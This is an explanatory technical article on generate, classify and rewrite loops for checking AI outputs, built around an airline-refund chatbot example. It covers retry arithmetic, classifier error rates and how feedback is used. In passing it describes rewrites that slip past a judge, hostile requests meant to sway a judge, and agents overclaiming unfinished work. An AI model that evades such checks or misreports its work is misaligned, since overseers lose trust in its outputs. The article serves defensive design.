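# Generate, Classify and Rewrite Loops for Language and Multimodal Models: Stopping Rules, Feedback Effects and Failure Modes

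## What the loop is and where it is used

In a generate, classify and rewrite loop, each output of a generative AI model must pass a check before anyone receives it. A model writes a draft, and a second component, the classifier, accepts or rejects it. If the classifier rejects the draft, the system tries again, often by asking a model to revise it, until a draft passes or the attempts run out. Companies use these loops in customer-service chatbots, and AI developers have used them to write training data. Similar loops check program code, images, video and robot actions.

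### A reply that must not promise a refund

Suppose an airline runs a support chatbot and forbids it to promise refunds, because only staff can approve them. Such a rule is practical because an airline can be held liable for false information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer had booked flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot had told the customer that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already flown, but the airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements and ordered it to pay $812.02.

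In the imagined case, a customer writes that the airline cancelled a flight and asks for the price of a hotel room. The model drafts: "I'm sorry that we cancelled your flight. We will refund your hotel bill within ten days." The classifier checks the draft against the policy and rejects it, giving the reason that the second sentence promises a refund when it should tell the customer that staff will decide. A model then rewrites the draft: "I'm sorry that we cancelled your flight. Please send us the receipt through the claims form, and our staff will decide whether we can pay it." The classifier accepts the new version, and the chatbot sends it. If the new version had still promised money, the classifier should have rejected it too. With no attempts left, the chatbot would send a standard apology and pass the conversation to an employee.

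In pseudocode the procedure looks like this:

```
rejected = []
draft = generator(request)
for attempt in 1 .. max_attempts:
    verdict, feedback = classifier(draft, policy)
    if verdict == accept:
        return draft
    rejected.append(draft)
    if attempt < max_attempts:
        draft = rewriter(request, draft, feedback)
return fallback(request, rejected)
```

The generator is the model that produces the first draft. The classifier can be a fixed rule, such as a search for the word "refund", a trained model, or a general-purpose language model prompted with the policy. A learned classifier that gives a score or a reasoned verdict is called a judge. Feedback is whatever the classifier returns besides its yes or no. The rewriter revises the rejected draft, and is often the same model as the generator with a different prompt. The attempt cap, `max_attempts`, counts the first draft, so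 a cap of two allows one rewrite. The fallback is what the system does when the attempts run out: refuse, return the best attempt so far, or hand the case to a person.

In this version, the classifier checks every draft before the loop can return it as accepted. A version that rewrote once more after the last check would return an unchecked draft.

### Four responses to a rejection

A system can rewrite a rejected draft or handle it in other ways. The alternatives differ mainly in how much information they need from the classifier.

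| Response | What happens to the refund reply | What the classifier must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The customer gets a standard message or an employee | A yes or no |
| Resample | The generator answers again from the same prompt, with no feedback | A yes or no |
| Rewrite the draft | A model revises the reply in light of the objection | A reason |
| Edit the span | Software or a model changes only the words that promise a refund | The place of the fault, and often a replacement |

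The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, chose to block failing answers in its live pilot. *Output guardrails* (2024), the project's decision record, describes one language model call that checks the finished answer, and a single standard message that users see if it fails. The team had considered a separate call for each rule, which would have been more transparent but slower and more expensive. It also planned to monitor the rate of false rejections, meaning good outputs that the classifier rejects, because these deprive users of useful answers.

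*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how DoorDash, the delivery company, checks replies from the chatbot that supports its couriers. The system first compares a reply with the relevant help articles, using a similarity measure that takes little computation. If the match is poor, a language model examines the reply more closely. The system can retry and check again, but each round adds waiting time. Since few replies fail, the engineers consider it effective to hand those cases to human agents. They credit the checks with a 90% cut in hallucinations (replies that the articles do not support), but do not explain how they measured it.

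Software libraries offer these responses as settings. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* gives the example of a model that outputs "damn you!". One setting returns nothing. Another sends the error message back to the model with a request for a correction. A third deletes the offending word and returns "you!", which contains no swearing but is no longer a sentence. Editing a span works better when the fault is self-contained. In another Guardrails AI example, the software replaces a person's name and email address with placeholders and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

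Retrying cannot fix some faults. Conductor's *Agent Guardrails*, part of the documentation for an open-source system that runs multi-step software processes, recommends a retry only when another generation could plausibly satisfy the rule. If the airline's model has no access to the customer's booking, rewriting the reply will not produce the correct booking details, so the system should block the reply or ask for help.

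### Origins

The simplest precursor of the loop is rejection sampling, a statistical method that draws a sample, tests it, and discards it and draws again if it fails. With a language model, this is called resampling. It needs no rewriter and no explanation from the classifier, but it doesn't use failed samples to improve later ones.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, added written criticism to the process. The researchers gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the same model to list what was harmful in its answer, and then to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The revision advised against the break-in for privacy and legal reasons. They produced four revisions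 per prompt, each using one of 16 written principles picked at random, and trained a new model on the results. This was not yet the full loop, because no classifier decided when to stop. Every answer went through the same number of revisions, although the first almost always removed most of the harm.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) added a stopping test to the loop. A single model wrote the draft, gave feedback and revised, with a separate prompt for each step. The researchers prompted it to give feedback that named the words to change and proposed a change. For a slow program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the model pointed to the repeated addition and proposed the formula N(N+1)/2. The loop ended when the feedback indicated that the output was good enough, or after at most four rounds. It returned the latest draft, even if the model had criticized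 that draft in its last feedback. Across seven tasks, with the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of the time, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over a single draft.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) deals with classifiers that return only pass or fail. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model turns the score and the record of the attempt into written advice. The actor then starts again with the advice in its prompt instead of editing the failed attempt. The system completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer, over a series of trials. On questions about Wikipedia articles, agents given advice solved some questions they had failed the first time, while agents that retried without advice solved none. The evaluator in this second experiment compared each answer with the known correct one,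 which a live customer-service system cannot do.

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) moved the check into the generation of a single answer. A language model normally produces text piece by piece and cannot take a piece back. RAIN has the model write a short stretch ahead, asks the same model whether the text so far is harmful, and then rewinds. It repeats this several times and uses the results to make harmless continuations more probable. The model answers the harm question twice, with options A and B swapped, to cancel out any bias toward choosing "A". For Meta's LLaMA 30B model, the share of harmless answers rose from 82% to 97% with no loss of helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4. Li and colleagues found their search much more efficient than plain resampling, but it is still slow. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues,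 2026) surveys 27 papers and lists only RAIN under "iterative rewrite". It leaves that category out of its tests because it took so much longer to run.

### A design that allows one repair

Products tend to use something much simpler than a search with rewinding. Conductor's *LLM with Guardrails* describes a complete workflow that allows one repair and then refuses.

The workflow first runs a fixed pattern search on the request, looking for payment-card numbers, national identity numbers and common phrases people use to try to override a chatbot's instructions. This search takes almost no compute, and a match stops the process. If there is no match, a small language model decides whether the policy permits the request. If it does, a larger model writes the answer.

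The small model then judges that answer. It receives the policy and the draft but not the customer's request, because a hostile request could contain text meant to influence the verdict. If the draft fails, the small model must list the violations and write an instruction specifying what to change. The larger model applies the instruction, with the added order "Change nothing else", and the small model checks the result. A second failure ends the process with a separate error code, so the operator can count these refusals separately from technical failures.

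In the airline's case, this design would give the model one chance to remove the promise of a refund. Conductor justifies the limit by warning that an unlimited loop "eventually produces something that just evades the judge". The warning is engineering advice rather than an experimental result, and other providers set different limits. The documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, suggests a hard limit for its rewriting loop, typically two to five rounds, after which the application returns the best response with a warning or falls back on a default message.

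### The verdict as a proxy

The warning about evasion depends on a difference between what the classifier tests and what people want. The airline wants customers to receive correct, useful answers that don't commit it to anything unauthorised, while its classifier tests whether a reply promises a refund. The verdict is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute for something harder to measure. If the judge gives a number, that number is a proxy score.

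In the Air Canada case, the chatbot invited the customer to fill in a refund application form within 90 days, but did not say that the airline would pay. A classifier that looked only for promises might well have accepted that reply. This would have been a false acceptance, meaning a bad output that the classifier lets through. To catch the error, a classifier would have had to compare the reply with the airline's bereavement policy. Classifiers can also reject acceptable outputs. A search for the word "refund" would reject "I cannot promise a refund", and Conductor warns that its card-number pattern will match some order numbers.

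More rigorous checks let fewer faulty drafts pass, but they can still miss some. The AWS system translates the claims in a reply into formal logic and tests them against written rules. A "valid" verdict amounts to a proof that those claims follow from the rules and the stated facts. But the proof covers only the claims the system translated, and it depends on the rules being right. These limits matter more in a loop, because each retry gives a faulty draft another chance to pass.

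For any such loop, we therefore need to ask whether the rewrite fixes the fault, whether the classifier detects the fault if it remains, and what else the rewrite changed.

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) directly compares resampling with rewriting. It uses 426 answers from four commercial models that scored below 7 out of 10 on an evaluator covering eight qualities, including safety, privacy and reliability. Resampling, with up to three retries, brought 49.1% of the answers up to the threshold, while a dedicated rewriting model that received the evaluator's feedback brought up 96.9%. The researchers work for the company that built the system, and the same evaluator both guided the rewrites and judged them, so the higher figure shows improvement in the evaluator's scores, which are only a proxy for quality. The advantage of rewriting also depended on the task. Among the 22 failing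 customer-support answers, resampling alone brought 95.5% up to the threshold.

Noticing a remaining fault is a separate task for the classifier, and *Self-Refine* did worst at it. On mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback on its own work was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, yet about a quarter of its first answers were wrong, so the feedback approved at least three-quarters of the wrong answers. The solve rate rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%. Madaan and colleagues saw gains of more than five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, so much of the weakness lay in checking rather than revising.

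Bai and colleagues found that harmlessness scores rose with each revision while helpfulness scores fell. Some of that loss is desirable when the request is for help with a break-in, but it is harder to justify in the ordinary business answers that Verma and colleagues included. In their study, a separate judge rated usefulness on a five-point scale, and the dedicated rewriter lowered the average from 4.70 to 3.65. When the original model repaired its own answers, usefulness did not fall, averaging 4.78, but only 60.3% of the answers reached the threshold, and 21 of the 169 that failed had become worse. Conductor's workflow has no step that would detect a loss of usefulness. After the repair, the judge receives the policy and the new answer but not the old one, so a rewrite that removed the promise of a refund and also dropped the link to the claims form would pass.

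## The classifier and the effect of its errors when outputs are retried

In a loop, a false rejection leads to another attempt, which may well succeed, but a false acceptance ends the loop and the customer receives the bad output. A classifier that works well as a one-time filter can therefore let through many more bad outputs when rejected outputs are retried.

### Fixed rules, trained classifiers and prompted judges

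A fixed rule is ordinary software, such as a pattern search or a unit test, which runs a program on sample inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. A text search takes almost no computation, and fixed rules nearly always classify the same draft the same way. They fail on cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee, as when a search for the word "refund" misses "we will pay your hotel bill".

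Tests for program code can be quite accurate. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), models repaired faulty programs, and 216 of the repairs passed the tests but differed from the known solution. Only 4 of these (1.85%) were wrong. For code-completion tasks, the same paper reports an error rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101. The researchers suspect that repairs do better because they start from nearly correct programs, so the tests have fewer errors to catch. The software around a test can also be faulty. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the checking programs of several public benchmarks and discarded 35 tasks from one because its software counted skipped tests as passes.

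A trained classifier is a model that has learned to choose among fixed answers. It returns a probability or score without written reasons. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that can also give reasons for its answer.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two trained classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three prompted judges, which were low-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five received the same 5,003 questions about essays, dialogues, chatbot replies and chemistry answers that people had already rated. Jev finished in 29 seconds, for about six cents. The prompted judges cost 29 to 325 times as much and took 30 to 220 times as long. In 27 accuracy comparisons with prompted judges, Jev was significantly more accurate in four, significantly less accurate in four, and not significantly different in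 the other 19.

Neither kind did very well on graded scales. On six of the seven sets that used them, Jev and all three prompted judges gave lower scores on average than the human raters. On one set of assistant replies, a rule that always gave the same score matched the human label 60% of the time. That was more often than Jev or any prompted judge, though not more often than the Decider at its best.

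| Classifier | Cost | Consistency | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Almost none for a text search, more for a large set of tests | Same verdict every time, apart from timeouts | Accepts faults that its author did not foresee, and rejects harmless text that matches a pattern |
| Trained classifier | Low | Same or nearly the same score every time | Scores more harshly than people do, and gives no reason that would reveal a mistake |
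| Prompted judge | Tens to hundreds of times higher | Can change its verdict on the same draft, mostly in borderline cases | Accepts plausible wrong answers, and scores more harshly than people do |

Systems usually run the fixed checks that need little compute first. If a draft must pass every check, the order doesn't change which drafts get through, but a text search that rejects 30% of drafts before they reach the judge saves 30% of the calls to it. The same idea works within a set of tests. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that wrong programs from small language models tend to fail on many inputs, not just a few unusual ones, so a small random selection of tests can remove most of them before the full set runs.

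Each added check also rejects some good drafts. If two checks each accept 95% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones, and their errors are independent, requiring both to accept a draft lets through about 90% of good drafts and 1% of bad ones. The evidence on shared errors below shows that independence is a strong assumption.

### The retry arithmetic

A classifier that returns a score needs a threshold, the lowest score at which the system accepts a draft. Let s be the chance that the classifier accepts a good draft, and f the chance that it accepts a bad one. Raising the threshold lowers both s and f, so the classifier accepts fewer bad drafts but also rejects more good ones.

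Let g be the chance that a draft is good in the first place. A draft can pass in two ways. It is good and the classifier accepts it, with probability gs, or it is bad and the classifier accepts it anyway, with probability (1 - g)f. This gives three formulas:

```
acceptance rate:                     a = gs + (1 - g)f
good share of accepted outputs:      gs / a
chance of an acceptance in N tries:  1 - (1 - a)^N
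```

The last line holds because each try fails with probability 1 - a, and the loop delivers nothing only if all N tries fail. Multiplying the last two lines gives the chance that the customer receives a good output. The formulas describe resampling, where g is the same on every try. A rewriter that uses feedback well would raise g with each try.

Take a classifier with s = 0.95 and f = 0.10. On an easy prompt, where 90% of drafts are good, 98.8% of accepted outputs are good. On a hard prompt, where only 20% of drafts are good, the figure is 70.4%, with the same classifier and the same threshold. This is what happens when the attempt cap rises from one to five:

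| | Good output | Bad output | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, 1 try | 85.5% | 1.0% | 13.5% |
| Easy prompt, 5 tries | 98.8% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| Hard prompt, 1 try | 19.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% |
| Hard prompt, 5 tries | 55.8% | 23.5% | 20.7% |

On the easy prompt, nearly all the deliveries that extra tries add are good. On the hard prompt, extra tries almost triple both good and bad deliveries, so the good share stays at 70.4% however many tries the system allows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calls this limit the precision ceiling. If the fallback is an employee who can solve the customer's problem, the extra good answers may not justify 15 more wrong ones per 100 hard prompts.

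Retries also change which threshold is best, because a loop can try again after a false rejection but not after a false acceptance. Suppose a stricter setting lowers s to 0.80 and f to 0.03. With one try on the hard prompt, good deliveries fall from 19% to 16%. With five tries, the strict setting delivers almost as many good outputs as the lenient one (55.5% against 55.8%) and far fewer bad ones (8.3% against 23.5%), but it uses the fallback more often (36% against 21%).

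Iyengar saw this pattern in data from an AI agent that fixed reported bugs in real software, with a language model scoring each fix. With a single attempt, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system discarded correct fixes and had nothing to replace them with. The study counted an empty answer as wrong. Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

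A trial with few attempts may be a poor guide to how a system that makes many will perform. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed loops that resample until the score passes a threshold. If each draft passes with probability a, the average number of tries is 1/a, so a very strict threshold means many tries. They proved that two classifiers can perform identically when the threshold is lenient and then diverge as it rises. Results depend on how well the classifier recognises the worst drafts when the threshold is lenient, and on whether the highest-scoring drafts are good when it is strict. A classifier that does well on the first measure may not do well on the second. Their experiments on mathematics questions showed the same divergence.

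### Why later acceptances deserve less trust

For any single prompt in this model, an output accepted on the fifth try is as likely to be good as one accepted on the first. But a real system receives a mixture of prompts and usually cannot separate the easy ones from the hard ones. Most easy prompts leave the loop after the first try, so later tries are mostly on hard prompts.

Suppose half the prompts are easy and half hard, with the same figures as before:

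| Attempt | Hard prompts among those still in the loop | Bad outputs among those accepted on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 84% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 97% | 26.8% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 29.5% |

A rejection is thus evidence about the prompt as well as the draft. An operator who sees only the overall error rate would miss this, because first-attempt acceptances make up most of the total. Recording the error rate for each attempt would reveal it.

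Real prompts do differ this much. In the data that Iyengar used, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have included a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### The limits of resampling

Retrying can produce correct answers that the system then fails to select. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured how often at least one was correct. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems, this share rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.4% with 10,000. But a system has to deliver one answer, and when the usual methods, majority vote or a trained scoring model, chose it, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from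 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied loops in which a classifier accepts or rejects each attempt. They used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with each collection's basic tests as the classifier. To check whether accepted programs were correct, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, much larger sets of tests that later researchers had added for the same tasks. On one task, a model had to return the positive numbers in a list. Its program also turned fractions into whole numbers, which the basic tests did not catch because they contained only whole numbers.

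Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed, which limits what retrying can do. If a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first try, and only 85% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, the weak model cannot catch up no matter how many times it resamples. Several models in the study fell short of GPT-4o for this reason. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than the correct ones. For example, they followed naming conventions less closely.

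Stroebl and colleagues then awarded 1 point for a correct program, deducted between 0 and 8 points for a wrong one that passed the tests, and scored giving up as 0. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below 10. With a penalty of 4 points, it was 5 or fewer for all four models in that comparison, and with a high enough penalty the best choice was not to try at all. The best number varied between models. When the penalty was low, it was much higher for the Code Llama family, and the researchers could not say why.

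If the harm from a wrong output is c times the benefit of a good one, another attempt is worthwhile only when the share of accepted outputs that are good exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c = 4. Stroebl and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones, that 58% of tasks were easy, and that the basic tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs. On those figures, 4% of accepted programs are wrong on easy tasks and 63% on hard ones. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, a second attempt is still worthwhile on average, but a third is not, because by then nearly all the remaining tasks are hard.

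### Newer models and tests that models write

The experiments by Stroebl and colleagues used models that are now old and human-written tests. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) shows that the limit Stroebl and colleagues described leaves room for large gains. A version of Alibaba's Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters (a measure of model size), given eight attempts and a set of visible tests, matched or beat one attempt by the 32-billion-parameter version on four sets of programming tasks. On BigCodeBench, which tests the use of many software libraries, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 62.7% and the larger one 56.6%. A 3-billion-parameter version scored below the 32-billion-parameter version on two of the four sets.

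These results are consistent with the earlier limit, which applies only when the strong model's first attempt is more reliable than the weak model's accepted output. Galanti and colleagues also did not penalize wrong answers, and their system returned an output even when no attempt passed. Extra attempts are least likely to hurt under these conditions.

Good tests are often unavailable, so the researchers also had the 7-billion-parameter model write its own. The system then chose among 50 attempts by looking for programs that agreed with each other and with the tests. On BigCodeBench, a compressed version of the model scored 46.3% with one attempt, 53.5% with its own tests and 67.9% with the visible tests. Many right and wrong programs gave identical results on the model's tests, so no method of counting passes could distinguish them.

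In *VerifierBench*, checkers usually erred by rejecting valid solutions. Yin and colleagues gave 19 recent models the instructions for 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or fixing a software bug, and had each model write a program to check other people's solutions. The checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. The best checkers overall, written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67% of valid solutions and 5% of invalid ones.

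The checkers' errors were heavily concentrated, so allowing a few more tries would not make up for s = 0.67, as it would under the retry formulas. In the records the researchers analysed, about nine in ten or more of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. A loop with such a checker always ends in the fallback, whatever the cap. For one banking task, the checker's list of permitted actions left out a harmless lookup, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions, which used that lookup. The model had tested its checker on a solution of its own, but that solution did not use the lookup. Yin and colleagues recommend confirming that a checker accepts a correct solution, and then that it accepts other solutions the task allows.

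A further difficulty is that stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch. Iyengar measured f for the basic HumanEval tests and found that it rose with the ability of the model that wrote the programs, from 1.5% for the early open model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weak models have more wrong programs among their accepted ones, because weak models write far more wrong programs in the first place. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, with those values of f and tests that accept every correct program. Then 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

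If a classifier outputs a score, an operator can correct for differences between generators by setting a separate threshold for each. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models (classifiers trained to score answers) scored answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the larger model more often. When Iyengar set the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is about what chance would produce. A company that upgrades its generator should therefore measure its classifier again, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

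### A judge that changes its verdict

Sometimes the judge checks the same bad draft again instead of a new one, because the rewriter returned it unchanged or the software repeated a call. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of accepting the draft each time, it gets through within five checks 41% of the time (1 - 0.9^5), even though it hasn't improved. If the system instead ran all five checks and followed the majority, the chance of accepting it would be under 1%.

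*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how much verdicts vary by asking two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own most common one. One judge gave the same verdict every time on 8 questions and the other did so on 10, but on a few questions both judges' verdicts split almost evenly. The test was hard because the answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality. Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' output reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

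A stronger judge was more consistent on a clearer task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents had disclosed that they left a job incomplete. It judged each of 774 cases eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over borderline cases, where it was unclear whether the agent had only failed to mention the unfinished work or had claimed to have finished.

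The 41% figure therefore applies to a draft on which the judge's verdict does vary between attempts. For most bad drafts the chance of a lucky pass is probably close to zero, and for borderline ones it may be well above 10%. Storing the verdict and reusing it whenever the same draft returns is a simple precaution.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. One that always prefers whichever answer comes first would be perfectly consistent and completely biased, as *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out. For the same reason, majority votes help only when most individual verdicts are correct. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine, drawing each verdict from a random member of a group of eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. On a set of mathematics problems,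 voting raised the share of wrong answers accepted (f) from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of right answers accepted (s) from 93.1% to 95.5%. Voting lowers the share of accepted outputs that are good whenever it raises f by a larger factor than s, as it did on the mathematics problems.

### Errors that generator and judge share

Voting failed on the mathematics problems because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges. A generator and a judge built on the same model may also share false information, and f is then highest for the mistakes that the generator makes most. In an extreme case, ChatGPT approved most of its own wrong mathematics answers in the *Self-Refine* experiments.

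*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, did so more often. This suggests using a judge from a different company than the generator. But the overlap was also greater among more accurate models, so the benefit may shrink as models improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that, when language models judged which of two answers was better, judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same provider. The two studies examined different tasks, so both may be right. A judge from another company is still a sensible choice, but its errors are unlikely to be independent of the generator's.

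Even a different kind of classifier may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch expected trained classifiers and prompted judges to make different errors, because only the prompted judges reason before they answer. But where Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the prompted judges gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending only Jev's uncertain cases to a prompted judge saved money, but it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the thresholds were chosen using the correct answers. In the earlier example, a second check with independent errors cut f from 10% to 1%. If the second check repeated 96% of the first one's false acceptances, f would fall only to 9.6%.

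Shared errors also change the effect of retries. The retry example gave every bad draft the same 10% chance of passing. The average would also be 10% if the judge accepted every bad draft on the hardest tenth of prompts and none on the rest. About 81% of deliveries on those hard prompts would be bad, and neither changing the cap nor adding a second judge with the same blind spot would help. All deliveries on the other prompts would be good. Raising the cap from one to five would then leave bad deliveries at about 8% overall, instead of increasing them to 23.5%.

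Real classifiers fall between these extremes. Iyengar found that the public tests for one set of programming contests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but many on a few. Stroebl and colleagues, however, found that the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts. An operator cannot tell these situations apart from an average value of f and needs several labelled drafts for each prompt to do so.

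A generator and a judge can also make the same mistake because they read the same prompt. *Verification Trap* (2026) added a false statement to programming tasks, such as that the input list was already sorted. Models that wrote tests from this prompt included fewer unsorted lists, so their tests were less likely to catch a program that worked only on sorted ones. An irrelevant statement did not have this effect. In the airline's case, a customer might write that an employee had already approved a refund. A generator that believed this would promise the money, and a judge that read the same message might accept the promise. Conductor's workflow withholds the customer's message from the judge to block deliberate manipulation, which would also keep a customer's honest mistake from misleading the judge.

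## How a rejection is turned into a rewrite

After a rejection, the software builds the rewriter a new prompt, which can include the request, the rejected draft and any feedback from the classifier. If the airline's rewriter receives only the draft and the word "rejected", its prompt doesn't show whether the fault was the promise of a refund, the ten-day deadline or the tone.

### What the rewriter sees

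Each part of the prompt carries a risk, whether the designer includes it or leaves it out:

| Part of the prompt | Risk of leaving it out | Risk of including it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The rewrite obeys the rule but no longer answers the customer | A false or manipulative statement in the request can mislead the rewriter too |
| The rejected draft | The system loses the parts that were fine | The rewriter stays close to a draft that needs replacing |
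| The broken rule | The rewriter guesses what was wrong | The rewriter changes just enough wording to get around the rule |
| The place of the fault | The rewriter changes sentences that were fine | The same fault survives elsewhere in the text |
| Earlier attempts | The rewriter makes a mistake again because it cannot see that it made it before | The prompt grows longer, and the rewriter may copy old drafts |

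Even a fixed rule can give useful feedback if its author writes an explanation in advance. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks AI agents' actions against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. When an action fails a condition, the system can return that condition as a plain-language hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". With a bare denial, the agent would know only that the action did not go ahead.

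### How specific the feedback should be

To measure how much detail in feedback helps models repair answers, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, deliberately damaged good answers. Gemini 3 Flash made a small change to each answer, such as deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every user instead of only the inactive ones. It also wrote three versions of the feedback, ranging from a bare statement that the answer was wrong to an explanation of how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair the answers, and a stronger model with access to the right fix checked the results.

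| Feedback | Repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Detail helped both models, but full instructions added 32 percentage points for the small one and only 9 for the large one. A company that uses a cheap model as its rewriter therefore has more reason to pay for detailed feedback. However, the rewriter needs a minimum level of ability to act on feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) tested whether versions of GPT-3 could remove specific offensive words from a sentence when asked, and only the largest ones did so more than a negligible share of the time.

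The benefit of detailed feedback also depends on the task. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds on puzzles that software could check without error. In Blocksworld, where the model plans how to restack a set of blocks, GPT-4 solved 60% of the puzzles when the software reported only that the plan was wrong, 87% when it identified the first faulty step, and 83% when it identified every fault. In graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 solved 38%, 37% and 34% with the same three kinds of feedback. A likely reason is that recolouring a point to remove one conflict can create another elsewhere, so knowing where a single conflict is doesn't help much in finding a solution.

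Naming every fault did no better than naming only the first, but these loops had 15 rounds to reach the later faults. When a design allows only one repair, as Conductor's does, the message needs to list every fault.

Extra detail in the feedback sometimes adds little. In *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025), language models repaired damaged formal models, structured descriptions that must obey fixed rules. Adding the fault's location to the validator's feedback produced only one more success overall, an improvement of 0.7 percentage points. The original feedback may already have made the location clear.

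Models sometimes fail to act on detailed, correct feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at questions with known answers. After each wrong attempt, a second model that could see the right answer explained the mistake without giving the answer away. On the science questions in GPQA, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% with these explanations and about 86% when told only that its answer was wrong. Even the lower figure should have been close to 100%, because the questions have four options and a model that never repeated a wrong choice would be right by the fourth attempt. The researchers found that models often kept choosing the same one or two options on multiple-choice questions.

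In the same study, OpenAI's o4-mini classified the failures on questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong at the end. It attributed 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the version and the set of questions, to the model not following clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to unclear or mistaken feedback. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) reports that correct feedback can also fail in visual tasks, because it is imprecise, gives no direction or leaves out a fault.

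A loop can produce a good repair and then fail to select it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed the inserted error with feedback but not without it. When a judge compared the two versions without seeing the feedback, it chose the repaired one only 54.6% of the time. The judge was the same model that had checked the repairs when given the right fix. A loop that returns the best attempt so far may therefore return a polished draft that still contains the fault. Giving the judge the original objection along with the drafts should reduce this risk.

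### Editing a span, rewriting the whole or starting again

A rewriter can replace only the faulty words, produce a new version of the whole text, or discard the draft and start again.

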